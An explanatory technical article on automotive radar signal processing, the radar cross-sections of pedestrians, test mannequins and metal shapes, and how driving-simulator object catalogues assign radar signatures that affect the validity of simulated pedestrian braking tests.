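# Radar Signatures in Driving Simulators and the Validity of Perception Tests

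## What does a simulated radar test consist of?

Automotive radar uses radio waves to measure the distance, speed and direction of objects around a car. Cars have had it since 1998, according to *A Methodology for Validation of a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (Ngo, 2023). It was first used for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, and later also for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Engineers test these functions on roads, on proving grounds and in driving simulators, which are programs that simulate a street, its traffic and the data the car's sensors would produce there.

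A simulated radar test replaces radio waves with numbers that someone has chosen to describe how each object would reflect them. An object's radar signature is everything about its echo that a radar can use: its strength, how it changes with viewing angle, how it spreads in space and its pattern of velocities. If a simulated pedestrian has the wrong signature, the result of a braking test may or may not differ from that of the same test with a real person. To tell whether it will, one needs to know roughly what the real sensor does.

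### One echo, from the antenna to the brakes

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead. Its radar transmits chirps, short bursts whose frequency rises at a steady rate, at about 77 GHz (a wavelength of 3.9 mm). *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps below for ordinary automotive sensors.

Part of each chirp hits the pedestrian and comes back after 0.27 microseconds, the time light needs for 80 m. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A mixer combines the echo with the outgoing signal, and a filter keeps only the difference between the two frequencies, the beat frequency $f$. A longer trip means a larger difference, so the distance $r$ follows directly:

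$$r = \frac{c f}{2S}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $S$ is the slope of the chirp in hertz per second. If the chirp rises by 300 MHz in 30 microseconds, the pedestrian at 40 m produces a beat frequency of about 2.7 MHz. Ordinary electronics can sample this frequency, although the radar wave oscillates 77 billion times a second.

The radar measures velocity by comparing the phase of the echo, its position within the wave's cycle, from one chirp to the next. It needs more than one chirp because each is so short that the Doppler shift within it is negligible, as Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) explain in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*. A phase change of $\Delta\varphi$ over the chirp interval $T_c$ corresponds to a velocity of $v = \lambda\,\Delta\varphi / (4\pi T_c)$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. In 30 microseconds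 the car gets only 0.4 mm closer, but this changes the phase by 77 degrees. Two Fourier transforms, one along each chirp and one across the chirps, then sort all echoes into a grid called the range–Doppler map. Each cell holds the power received from one combination of distance and velocity.

A radar measures direction with a row of receiving antennas. An echo from the side reaches them one after another, and the phase difference between neighbours gives the angle. Radar's weakness is its angular resolution, which straight ahead is about $2/N$ radians for $N$ channels with antennas half a wavelength apart. A sensor with twelve channels can separate directions 9.5 degrees apart, which is 6.7 m at a distance of 40 m, so two people on the same kerb appear as one object unless they differ in distance or speed. Newer high-resolution sensors can separate directions about one degree apart.

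The software now picks echoes out of the noise by comparing each cell of the map with a threshold. A cell above the threshold becomes a detection, which is a point with a range, an angle, a velocity and often a strength. Many sensors compute the angle only at this stage, for the cells that have passed. A clustering algorithm, commonly DBSCAN, groups neighbouring detections into objects and discards groups with very few points, so a distant pedestrian who returns only a point or two can be discarded even though the radar detected them. A tracker, often a Kalman filter, then follows each object from frame to frame and bridges moments without a detection. Finally, a simple braking function computes the time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if car and pedestrian keep their present motion, and brakes once this falls below a limit. At 40 m and 50 km/h the TTC is 2.9 seconds.

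### Echo power, noise and chance

The radar equation gives the power that comes back. In ETSI's *Short Range Devices (SRD) and Ultra Wide Band (UWB)* (2023), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, it has this form for a radar that sends and receives with the same antenna:

$$P_{RX} = \frac{P_{TX}\, G^2 \lambda^2}{(4\pi)^3 D^4} \times RCS$$

- $P_{RX}$ is the power of the echo at the receiver, in watts.
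- $P_{TX}$ is the power of the transmitter, in watts.
- $G$ is the antenna gain, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in one direction compared with an even spread.
- $\lambda$ is the wavelength, in metres.
- $D$ is the distance to the object, in metres.
- $RCS$ is the radar cross-section of the object, in square metres.

The echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance because the signal spreads out twice. On the way out, the power spreads over a sphere of area $4\pi D^2$. The object intercepts a little of it and scatters it, and the scattered power spreads over a second sphere of the same size on the way back. The antenna collects what falls on its effective area, $G\lambda^2/4\pi$. With a transmitter of 10 milliwatts, a gain of 100 and an object of 1 m² at 40 m, the echo has about 0.3 trillionths of a watt. At 20 m it is sixteen times stronger. Ngo's version of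 the equation also divides by a loss factor, which covers attenuation in rain and fog, among other things.

The radar cross-section (RCS) measures, as an area, how strongly an object reflects radar energy back to the sensor. It is the area that would intercept enough incoming power to produce the observed echo if all of that power were re-radiated equally in every direction. This area may differ from that of the object's silhouette. RCS depends on the object's size, shape and material, the radar's frequency, and the aspect angle, which is the direction from which the radar illuminates the object.

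Since values range over several powers of ten, engineers usually state them on a logarithmic scale relative to one square metre, in dBsm:

$$RCS_{\text{dBsm}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{RCS}{1\ \text{m}^2}\right)$$

A radar cross-section (RCS) of 10 m² is 10 dBsm, and 0.1 m² is −10 dBsm. Zhou and colleagues cite averages of around 10 dBsm for a normal car and 20 dBsm for a large vehicle; a pedestrian reflects much less. In the radar equation, received power is proportional to the RCS and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance, so if the RCS is wrong by some factor, the detection range changes only by the fourth root of that factor.

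Whether the radar detects an object depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the echo divided by the power of the noise in the same cell. The receiver generates noise, and the road surface and other radars add unwanted signals. *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier work that too much phase noise, a jitter in the transmitted wave, can hide a pedestrian's echo entirely.

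The threshold therefore has to follow the noise. Automotive radars use a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which estimates the noise from the cells around the one under test. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the basic version. The threshold is $T = a P_n$, where $P_n$ is the average power of $M$ neighbouring cells, and the factor $a$ follows from the false-alarm probability $P_{FA}$ that the designer accepts:

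$$a = M\left(P_{FA}^{-1/M} - 1\right)$$

With 56 neighbours, the number in that paper, and one false alarm per 10,000 cells, $a$ is 10, so an echo must be more than 10 dB above the estimated noise to be detected. For one false alarm per million cells, $a$ rises to 15.7, about 12 dB, and some weak but real objects are missed. Zhou and colleagues note that safety-critical radars keep the threshold at 10 dB or less and filter out the false points later.

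Noise and echo both fluctuate. If a pedestrian's arm moves by one millimetre, a quarter of a wavelength, its echo can switch from reinforcing the echo of the torso to cancelling it. Detection is thus a matter of probability. In a standard textbook model, in which the power of the echo varies randomly around its mean and the noise level is known, the probability of detection in one frame is

$$P_D = P_{FA}^{\,1/(1+SNR)}$$

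with the mean SNR as a plain ratio. At one false alarm per 10,000 cells, a mean SNR of 10 gives a 43% chance of detection, an SNR of 20 gives 65%, and an SNR of 100 gives 91%. Real echoes follow this curve only approximately, but there is no sharp distance at which a person becomes detectable.

### The same chain in software

A simulated test starts with a scenario that specifies the road, the weather, and the starting positions and movements of everyone in the scene. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) defines each scenario in its emergency-braking test with only three numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the distance at which the approaching car triggers the pedestrian to walk.

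The objects in the scene come from the simulator's object catalogue, a library of ready-made pedestrians, vehicles and shapes. The catalogue also stores the properties that the simulated sensors read, which for radar means the signature. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a published safety case, gave all pedestrians one signature and all basic shapes, such as spheres and cubes, another.

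The next component is the radar sensor model, the software that computes what a radar would report in the scene. It takes exact positions and speeds from the simulator and turns them into imperfect measurements. Ngo separates the sensor from the environment and wave propagation. This distinction matters because a wave can bounce off a guardrail on its way back and produce a ghost object where nothing stands, which a model of the sensor alone cannot reproduce.

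From this point, the test may use the same software as the car. The perception code can cluster and track the artificial detections as it would real ones, and the braking function can act on the result. A simulated vehicle then computes how the car slows down, the clock advances by a fraction of a second, and the loop starts again with the car in its new position. In this setup, which engineers call closed-loop testing, if the car brakes late, the next echo comes from a nearer pedestrian.

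Sensor models differ in the point at which they hand their results over to the software under test.

| Output of the sensor model | What it contains | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | The received signal before any threshold | Signal processing, detection and all later steps |
| Detections | Points with range, angle, velocity and often strength | Clustering, classification, tracking |
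| Object list | Finished objects with position, speed and often class | Planning and braking logic |

*A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors* (Magosi, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a common division of radar models into three classes. Low-fidelity models take the list of true objects and pass on those within the sensor's field of view that aren't hidden. Medium-fidelity models add a probability of detection and some material properties. High-fidelity models follow waves or rays through the full three-dimensional scene and deliver raw data. These labels are not used consistently, however. *An Approach to Modeling and Developing Virtual Sensors* (Barabás, Iclodean and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of "Hi-Fi" sensors, including radar, in CarMaker, a simulator widely used in the car industry. This class corresponds to medium fidelity in the three-class division, and CarMaker's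 most detailed class is called "raw signal interface".

The choice of level determines whether the radar signature matters. A model that lists every visible object in the field of view gives the same output for a pedestrian with a radar cross-section of 1 m² as for one with 0.01 m². This simplification can be sensible. Ngo mentions tests in which engineers deliberately remove an object from the list to see how the planning software responds.

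### Testing a part, testing the car

A component test examines one part of the chain from sensor to brakes. For example, an engineer might feed simulated detections to the clustering algorithm and count how many pedestrians it recovers. A system-level test runs the whole chain and evaluates the vehicle's behavior, such as whether it stops in time.

Good results in a component test do not guarantee good results in a closed-loop test, and the reverse is also true. A radar that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of five does poorly in a component test, but the car may still stop because the tracker fills every gap. Missing only one frame in twenty can still cause a crash if the misses all fall in the same critical half-second. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites several experiments in which fixed-input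 and closed-loop tests gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

Some system-level tests keep part of the hardware. Magosi and colleagues describe test benches that send artificial echoes through the air to a real radar. The radar's own electronics detect the echo, but the echo usually represents a single point with a range, speed, direction and RCS, and somebody still has to assign the RCS.

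### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a model's output matches the real sensor's output in the same situation. Validity is whether a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it about the real system.

A crude model that reports true positions without noise is enough to test whether the braking function commands full braking within a tenth of a second once the object list contains a pedestrian with a TTC of one second. Ray tracing would add only computing time. Suppose a team instead wants to know how early the radar detects a child who steps out between parked cars. It uses a detailed model with reflections from every bumper, but the catalogue entry for the child has an adult's radar signature. The model is accurate in many other respects, but the answer depends on that signature. If the simulated car stops and the real one would not, the result is a false pass.

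Sorokin and colleagues measured how often a simulator's level of detail changes a test's verdict. They ran 592 scenarios with two driving systems, each in a crude and a detailed simulator. For the pedestrian scenario, the crude simulator supplied true positions and simple vehicle motion, while the detailed one simulated a lidar (a laser scanner, not a radar) and fuller physics. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly on passes. The paper also states that the crude simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the precision and recall figures in its own footnote imply the opposite. In a later check, the team took pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and reran a sample in the detailed one, where 20% failed. The experiment shows that fidelity can change a verdict, but because it included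 no road tests, it can't establish which verdicts hold for a real car.

Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues measured more than one of the following: the match between simulated and real sensor data, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and the safety outcome. Most of the literature therefore cannot show whether an error in the sensor data leads to an error in the test's verdict.

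### Why engineers simulate pedestrian collisions

The most important tests of a pedestrian braking system are those in which it may fail to stop, and nobody can run them with real people. Lambertenghi and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on public roads to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and a software update can require new evidence. Proving grounds are safer and more repeatable, but testing there takes time and money and requires a vehicle that already exists.

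A simulator can run before the first prototype does. It can also repeat a near-collision while changing only the pedestrian's speed or the radar signature. Simulation is also fast. In the detailed simulator, Sorokin and colleagues ran an average of 360 pedestrian scenarios in three hours on a single computer. In about 76 of them, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

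## How do real pedestrians and simple shapes reflect radar?

When an adult turns on the spot in front of a 77 GHz radar, the RCS changes by a factor of more than forty. Abadpour, Marahrens and colleagues (2021), in *Backscattering Behavior of Vulnerable Road Users Based on High-Resolution RCS Measurements*, measured a 170 cm tall volunteer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a 76–81 GHz radar. The RCS ranged from −16.6 to 0 dBsm (0.02 to 1 m²), depending on the aspect angle. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of RCS, so a radar that can just detect this person at 100 m from the angle with the highest RCS would have to come within 38 m to detect them from the angle with the lowest.

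### The body as a whole

A person is more than 400 wavelengths tall at this frequency. Each patch of skin perpendicular to the line of sight reflects the wave back like a small curved mirror, and the radar receives the sum of many echoes. If the person turns by even one degree, this sum changes, because a shoulder 20 cm from the axis of rotation moves 3.5 mm, almost a whole wavelength.

At 77 GHz, skin reflects about a third of the power that hits it head-on and absorbs almost all the rest. This follows from the electrical properties of skin given by Deep, Held and colleagues (2020) in *Radar cross-sections of pedestrians at automotive radar frequencies using ray tracing*. They computed the RCS of a walking man by recording his movements with 17 sensors on his body, fitting a figure made of 3,052 triangles to each moment, and following many parallel rays from the radar to the figure and back.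 Over one stride of 1.1 seconds, with the radar in front of him, at 45 degrees and at his side, the RCS ranged from −10 to +5 dBsm. The maximum is 5 dB above the one from Karlsruhe, but the person, the posture and the method all differ, so one can't tell how much of the difference is due to walking.

A pedestrian's echo varies even when they stand still. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured people in the laboratory in the 24 and 77 GHz bands (*Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans*, 2013). Manfredi, Russo and colleagues analysed its data for one person between 23 and 28 GHz (*Efficient Simulation Tool to Characterize the Radar Cross Section of a Pedestrian*, 2020) and found an average RCS of −5.5 dBsm from the front, −2.2 from behind, −3.9 from the right and −5.0 from the left. A body is nearly symmetrical, so the difference between left and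 right probably comes from small involuntary movements on the turntable. In their simulation, shifting the person by 5 to 30 cm changed the RCS at individual angles by several decibels.

The Karlsruhe team measured a dummy and also found the strongest echo from behind. Its weakest echo came from the sides, whereas the Centre's weakest echo from a person came from the front. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car has one side facing it, so the measurements don't agree on whether the person reflects less than average in this most common test scenario.

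Taller and broader people reflect more. The Joint Research Centre found that height had a significant effect, particularly at 77 GHz. Abadpour and colleagues compared five people and found the strongest torso echo from the stoutest and the weakest echoes from the thinnest and a child-sized person. Varshney, Senic and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Specific Geometric-Stochastic Channel Model for Scattering from ISAC Targets*, measured three walking adults at 28 GHz and obtained means of −1.4 dBsm for a 1.60 m woman, 0.8 dBsm for a 1.69 m man and 1.6 dBsm for a 1.85 m man. Their transmitter and receiver stood in different places around the person, so these values aren't directly comparable with those of a car radar. The standard deviation around each mean was about 8 dB, a factor of six, far more than the 3 dB difference between the shortest and tallest person.

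Clothing usually has little effect on how pedestrians reflect radar. Thin, dry fabric absorbs a negligible part of the signal, according to earlier work that Abadpour and colleagues cite, although thicker clothes can shift the angles at which the echo peaks or vanishes. The Joint Research Centre found a minimal effect except with very thick clothes.

### Which parts of the body reflect

An ordinary car radar cannot separate a person's head from the feet. Abadpour and colleagues put a plastic lens in front of their radar to find out where on the body the echo comes from. The lens narrowed the beam to 1.3 degrees, which is a spot about 20 cm wide at 9 m. They scanned each person vertically and horizontally in one-degree steps, and the radar's 5 GHz bandwidth let them separate reflections only 3 cm apart in distance. Each person had to stand still for about 20 minutes per viewing direction.

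The result is a set of scattering centres, points on an object that distinct parts of the echo appear to come from. From the front, the thinnest volunteer had scattering centres of up to −14 dBsm. The team ignored everything below −35 dBsm. In all five people, the torso contributed most, followed by the legs and then the head.

Simulating a person with scattering centres also takes little computation. Instead of thousands of triangles, the simulator moves a few dozen points, each with its own strength, and adds up their echoes. The hard part is choosing the strengths. A common method replaces each body part with an ellipsoid of about the right size and calculates its strength with a formula. Deep and colleagues compared an ellipsoid model of a man with a real recording of him. The model reproduced the pattern of distances and velocities closely, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98, but its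 echo was much too weak. On a similarity measure that also accounts for strength, where 1 means identical, the ellipsoids scored below 0.002. The team then adjusted the strengths of 23 points until their sum matched the ray-traced RCS, and the score rose to between 0.81 and 0.99. Realistic motion therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated pedestrian becomes detectable at the right distance.

The ellipsoids themselves may not be the cause of the error. Manfredi and colleagues also built a person from simple shapes (a sphere for the head, a box-like torso and cylinders for most of the rest), but computed the echo from the whole surface rather than from one formula per body part. At 23 to 28 GHz, their result averaged over all angles was within 1.7 dB of the measured one, though the modeled echo from behind was still 3.3 dB too weak.

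### Micro-Doppler

The arms and legs of a walking person move at other speeds than the torso, and the echo contains all of these speeds at once. Engineers call the additional velocities micro-Doppler. A part that moves towards the radar at velocity $v$ shifts the frequency of its echo by

$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

When a man walked towards the 77 GHz radar used by Deep and colleagues, his torso produced a strong line at about 1.5 m/s, a Doppler shift of 770 Hz. His limbs produced much weaker echoes at up to 5 m/s, or 2,570 Hz, and some at negative velocities as they swung back. Each measurement used 1,024 chirps over 63 milliseconds, which let the radar separate velocities only 0.03 m/s apart.

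A classifier, the program that decides whether an object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car, can use the differences in velocity within an object in several ways. The simplest is to calculate the spread of velocities from a single measurement. All parts of a braking car except its wheels have nearly the same velocity, while those of a pedestrian differ by several metres per second. A classifier can also track how the spread grows and shrinks with each step, but this takes at least half a stride, about 0.55 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.6 m. Some classifiers are neural networks that receive the whole spectrogram, a picture of the received power at each velocity over time, and learn the differences from examples.

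Radar measures only the part of an object's velocity that points towards or away from the sensor. In a second recording by Deep and colleagues, the man walked across the radar's field of view and the Doppler values became quite low. A crossing pedestrian therefore gives the classifier less information about how parts of the body move relative to each other than one who walks towards the car. All parts of a sphere or cube that slides across a simulated road move at the same velocity, so it provides no such information.

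A realistic simulation needs both a velocity and a reflection strength for each moving part. *Modeling Backscattering Behavior of Vulnerable Road Users Based on High-Resolution Radar Measurements* (Abadpour, 2023) combined the Karlsruhe measurements with motion capture to assign RCS values to moving limbs. Because the resulting models contain so many points, the thesis also describes an algorithm that merges them into a few virtual scattering centres.

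### Mannequins as stand-ins

Test tracks use mannequins instead of people. Simulator developers often calibrate their simulated pedestrians to these mannequins, so any difference between the mannequins and real people carries over into the simulation. The standard ISO 19206-2 specifies the size, shape and reflective properties of adult and child mannequins (ISO, 2018).

On average, dummies match people well. The Joint Research Centre found that its dummies reflected slightly less than people. Abadpour and colleagues compared a foam dummy with a volunteer of the same size, both in thin cotton clothes, and found that individual body parts differed by at most 2 dB. The right elbow, for example, measured −20 dBsm on the person and −21 dBsm on the dummy. From the side, however, the brightest single point was 2.5 dB stronger on the dummy. The comparison also involved only one person, the thinnest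 of the five, so it is weak evidence of how well one mannequin represents adults in general. *Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests* reports that dummies can replace people at distances of 5 to 15 m but that the deviations grow farther out. Automatic braking at city speeds has to start working well beyond 15 m.

In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mannequin gives the same echo each time it is measured. Working for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), they measured one adult and one child mannequin with two production car radars, one from Continental and one from Bosch. A robotic cart carried the radars in a straight line from 40 m to 4 m at walking pace, while the mannequin stood in one of four orientations. The team took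 everything apart and put it back together between sessions.

They used two procedures, each in ten sessions. The first mostly follows ISO 19206-2, with the radar 50 cm above the ground and five approaches. The second uses parts of ISO 19206-3, the standard for dummy cars, with one approach at each of three radar heights (23, 48 and 90 cm). Part of the echo reflects off the road and interferes with the direct echo, which strengthens the signal at some distances and weakens it at others. These distances depend on the height of the radar, so averaging over three heights should remove some of the effect. In both procedures, the software smooths the RCS over a 5 m window and averages it across the approaches.

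ISO 19206-2 gives example upper and lower limits for the RCS at each distance. With the single-height procedure and the Bosch radar, the adult mannequin facing the sensor stayed within these limits for 100% of the distance in some sessions but only 7% in another. With the three-height procedure, nine sessions reached 100% and one reached 35%. The adult mannequin's results were more consistent from the side, which helps tests with crossing pedestrians. In that orientation, every session of the three-height procedure reached 100% with both radars. The child mannequin's results varied in all orientations.

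These percentages measure consistency more than likeness to a human. The example limits are for a single unnamed radar, and the standard recommends deriving new ones for each sensor model from measurements of real people. Rossman and colleagues had to copy the curves from a printed graph.

They attribute the variation to the mannequins because the radars were stable. In each session, the team measured two corner reflectors, which consist of three metal plates at right angles and have a known RCS, and computed a correction for each radar. Excluding one entry in the Bosch table that does not match the average of its source values, the correction varied by only about 0.8 dB over the ten three-height sessions, which supports their conclusion about repeatability. The absolute values are less certain because the Bosch radar needed a correction 2 to 3.6 dB larger for the small reflector than for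 the large one, and the team applied the average of the two to all measurements.

Mannequins also reproduce only part of a pedestrian's motion. Motors can swing the legs of the NHTSA models at the hip, but the arms stay where the tester puts them, so the micro-Doppler of a walking person's arms is missing. The legs were also still in this study.

### Metal spheres, cubes and cones

The echoes of simple metal shapes can be calculated with short formulas, and a small shape can have a larger RCS than a much bigger object. One of the corner reflectors in Karlsruhe was 4.4 cm high and had an RCS of 0.3 dBsm, slightly more than the volunteer had from the direction that gave the strongest echo.

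A sphere much larger than the wavelength has an RCS equal to the area of its silhouette, $\pi r^2$, which doesn't depend on the exact wavelength. For a radius of 0.5 m, the RCS is 0.79 m², or −1 dBsm, from every direction. Only a small patch in the middle of the sphere faces the radar directly and reflects the wave back, while the rest reflects it elsewhere.

A flat plate seen head-on reflects all of the wave straight back, and the echoes from all parts of its surface arrive in step:

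$$RCS = \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2}$$

Here $A$ is the area of the plate. At a wavelength of 3.9 mm, a 1 m² plate has an RCS of 830,000 m², or 59 dBsm, about a million times that of the sphere, which has nearly the same silhouette.

The value collapses as soon as the plate turns. Physical optics, the approximation that Swart and Snoeij (1994), in *Modeling Radar Scatter from Distributed Targets Using a Coupled Scatterer Approach*, use for a square plate, treats each point of the surface as part of a flat mirror and adds up the echoes. For a plate with side $a$, turned by an angle $\theta$, it gives

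$$RCS(\theta) = \frac{4\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}\cos^2\theta\left(\frac{\sin(ka\sin\theta)}{ka\sin\theta}\right)^2, \qquad k = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

For a side of 1 m, the echo first drops to zero at 0.11 degrees from head-on, then rises and falls in lobes that get weaker as the angle grows. At 5 degrees, the lobes peak at about 42 m² (16 dBsm), 43 dB below the head-on value.

The same approximation gives the results for the other shapes. Each object in the table stands upright and is 1 m high and 1 m wide. The angle between the cone's axis and its side, $\alpha$, is 26.6 degrees.

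| Metal object | RCS from the brightest direction | Value at 77 GHz | Seen horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | $\pi r^2$ | −1 dBsm | −1 dBsm |
| Cube | $4\pi A^2/\lambda^2$ | 59 dBsm | 59 dBsm if one face points exactly at the radar |
| Cylinder | $2\pi r h^2/\lambda$ | 29 dBsm | 29 dBsm from all sides |
| Cone | $8\pi h^3 \sin\alpha\,/\,(9\lambda\cos^4\alpha)$ | 27 dBsm | roughly −35 dBsm |
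| Square pyramid | $4\pi A^2/\lambda^2$, with $A$ = 0.56 m² for one face | 54 dBsm | roughly −5 dBsm at most |

The cylinder falls between the sphere and the plate because it curves in one direction and is straight in the other. The cone and the pyramid reflect strongly only when viewed from 27 degrees above the horizontal, perpendicular to their sides. Their sides deflect a horizontal wave upwards at 53 degrees, over the car. The car receives mainly a weak echo from the edge of the base, which physical optics can estimate only roughly. The pyramid reaches −5 dBsm if this edge is exactly perpendicular to the line of sight, and far less if it is a few degrees off.

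For a radar at the height of a car's bumper, five metal objects of the same height and width differ by up to 94 dB in how strongly they reflect the signal. No single value could represent them all, even if the formulas were exact on a road.

### Why the formulas fail on a road

The formulas assume that the radar wave is flat when it reaches the object. A real wave spreads out as a sphere and reaches the centre of a plate before it reaches the edges. If the object has a width $D$ and the distance is $R$, the edges lag by $D^2/8R$. The usual rule for the far field, the region in which this lag is negligible, is

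$$R \geq \frac{2D^2}{\lambda}$$

An object's far field begins at the distance where the radar wave reaching its edges lags the wave reaching its centre by one sixteenth of a wavelength. At 77 GHz, this distance is 514 m for an object 1 m wide, well beyond the distances at which a car brakes. For a person 1.76 m tall, Manfredi and colleagues calculated 475 to 578 m at 23 to 28 GHz, and the same rule gives 1.6 km at 77 GHz.

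When a metal cube is 40 m ahead of the car, the wave travels 3.1 mm farther to the edges of the front face than to its centre. Over the round trip the difference is 6.2 mm, or 1.6 wavelengths, so the echoes from different parts of the face partly cancel each other. Dogaru (2021) explains in *Near-Field Target Scattering Characterization and Radar Modeling* that the RCS of a large square plate at close range tends towards $\pi R^2$, whatever its size. That is 37 dBsm at 40 m, 31 dBsm at 20 m and 25 dBsm at 10 m. A simulator that uses the textbook value of 59 dBsm overestimates the echo by 22 dB at 40 m and by 34 dB at 10 m.

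An RCS of $\pi R^2$, which grows with distance, describes a mirror reflection. It cancels two powers of the distance in the radar equation, so the echo's power falls with $1/R^2$ instead of $1/R^4$. The radar would receive exactly this power from a copy of itself at twice the distance, which is where its mirror image appears. *Novel Electromagnetism-Based Radar Propagation Model for 5G and Beyond* (De Saint Moulin, Craeye and colleagues, 2023) derives this connection between the radar equation and the mirror reflections that ray-tracing programs calculate.

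A round plate behaves even more oddly. For a radius $a$, Dogaru gives

$$RCS = 2\pi R^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{k a^2}{R}\right)$$

which swings between zero and $4\pi R^2$. With a metal disc of radius 0.5 m, the RCS would be 44 dBsm at 43 m and zero at 32 m. A car at 50 km/h covers this distance in 0.8 seconds. Real discs are never so perfect, and the car would have to stay exactly on the disc's axis, but the example shows how little a single RCS value can mean at short range.

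The effect depends on the shape. Dogaru finds that the RCS of a long, narrow plate is proportional to $R$. The upright cylinder follows the same rule, so its RCS falls from 29 dBsm to about 18 dBsm at 40 m and 15 dBsm at 20 m. A sphere's RCS hardly changes because its echo comes from such a small patch. Manfredi and colleagues simulated a metal sphere with a radius of 10 cm at 3.4 m and 25 m, and both results were within 0.25 dB of theory.

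People reflect radar more like the sphere than the plate. Each curved part of the body reflects from a small patch, and the RCS of each patch changes little with distance. But the timing between the patches' reflections does change, which moves the peaks and gaps to other angles. Abadpour and colleagues treat a person's RCS as independent of distance. This is probably a fair approximation for an average over many angles, but a value measured at one exact angle at 9 m may not hold at 40 m.

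Reflection also depends on the material. All values in the table are for perfect conductors, and a sphere with the electrical properties of skin would have about −6 dBsm at 77 GHz instead of −1. Plastics reflect even less. Relative permittivity measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and a plastic with a value of 2.5 reflects about 5% of the power at each surface and lets most of the rest through. Rigid foam can have a permittivity close to 1, that of air. Abadpour and colleagues placed their calibration sphere on a foam stand because the stand produced almost no echo. A cube made of this foam would be nearly invisible to the radar, although a metal cube of the same shape has 59 dBsm in the table.

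Even a metal box rarely reaches its theoretical value. A dent 1 mm deep lengthens the radar signal's round trip by 2 mm, about half a wavelength, so the echo from the dent cancels some of the echo from the rest of the box.

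## How do object catalogues assign radar signatures?

In a driving simulator, the strength of an object's radar echo usually depends on its entry in the object catalogue. The entry may contain tens of thousands of radar values, a single value or none. If the scenario author doesn't set a value, the software uses a default, which in some tools can give a pedestrian the radar signature of a car.

### From the menu to the sensor

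The driving simulation tools from MathWorks, which makes the programming environment MATLAB, are one example of how such an entry reaches the sensor. Users can build a scenario in an app or in code. The steps below follow two MathWorks reference pages, *Driving Scenario Designer* for the app and *actorProfiles* for the function that collects the catalogue data.

1. The author picks a class from a menu. The app starts with six: car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian, jersey barrier (a low concrete wall) and guardrail.
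2. The app creates an actor, which is a box with the default dimensions and RCS of its class. The author can overwrite both.
3. The software compiles a record for each actor, called its profile, and the radar model receives all profiles. An author who writes code has to pass them on explicitly.
4. At each time step, the radar model receives every actor's position, orientation and velocity along with an ID number, which identifies the matching profile.

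A profile contains the ID and class numbers, the length, width and height, the centre of rotation, a surface mesh, and a table of RCS values with the angles they apply to. It has no field for materials, clothing or moving limbs. Roadside barriers also have profiles. One example in the documentation has a car, a bicycle and 240 barrier segments, and each segment counts as an actor, which brings the total to 242.

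### Does a pedestrian get its own value?

Each class has its own default RCS in the app, but in code the class number is only a label. MathWorks' *actor*, the page for the function that creates actors, recommends giving the same number to objects with similar dimensions or RCS patterns, but leaves the numbering scheme to users. Its example code assigns a truck to class 2 and also specifies the truck's length, width and height, which would be unnecessary if the class number supplied them.

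The same page lists typical values for authors to enter: −8 dBsm for a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, 0 dBsm for a motorcycle and 10 dBsm for a car. An example in MathWorks' *drivingScenario* gives a pedestrian a class number and dimensions but doesn't set an RCS. The omission is harmless there because the example only draws outlines and contains no radar, but copying the line into a radar test would also leave the pedestrian's RCS unset.

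According to MathWorks' *drivingRadarDataGenerator*, the radar model uses an RCS of 10 dBsm from every direction if a profile doesn't specify one. Missing dimensions default to 4.7 by 1.8 by 1.4 m, which are typical values for a car. If there is only one profile, the model applies it to all actors. The older *Radar Detection Generator*, which MathWorks now recommends only for users who need to generate C or C++ code, has the same default RCS.

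Raising an object's RCS from −8 to 10 dBsm multiplies the RCS by 63 and the detection range by 2.8. In MathWorks' *Model Radar Sensor Detections*, a simulated car drives towards a stationary car with a pedestrian on the pavement beside it. The moving car's radar has a 90% chance of detecting an object of 0 dBsm at 100 m. It detects the stationary car throughout the 150 m approach, but its detections of the pedestrian, who has an RCS of −8 dBsm, become less consistent near 70 m. With the default of 10 dBsm, the pedestrian would be about as easy to detect as the car.

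MathWorks also offers a radar model for scenes in the game engine Unreal, with a very different default. *Simulation 3D Probabilistic Radar* states that every object has an RCS of −20 dBsm unless the user adds a configuration block. According to *Simulation 3D Probabilistic Radar Configuration*, that block assigns signatures by type number (4 for pedestrians, 10 for vehicles, 67 for deer) and gives all types without their own value the same fallback.

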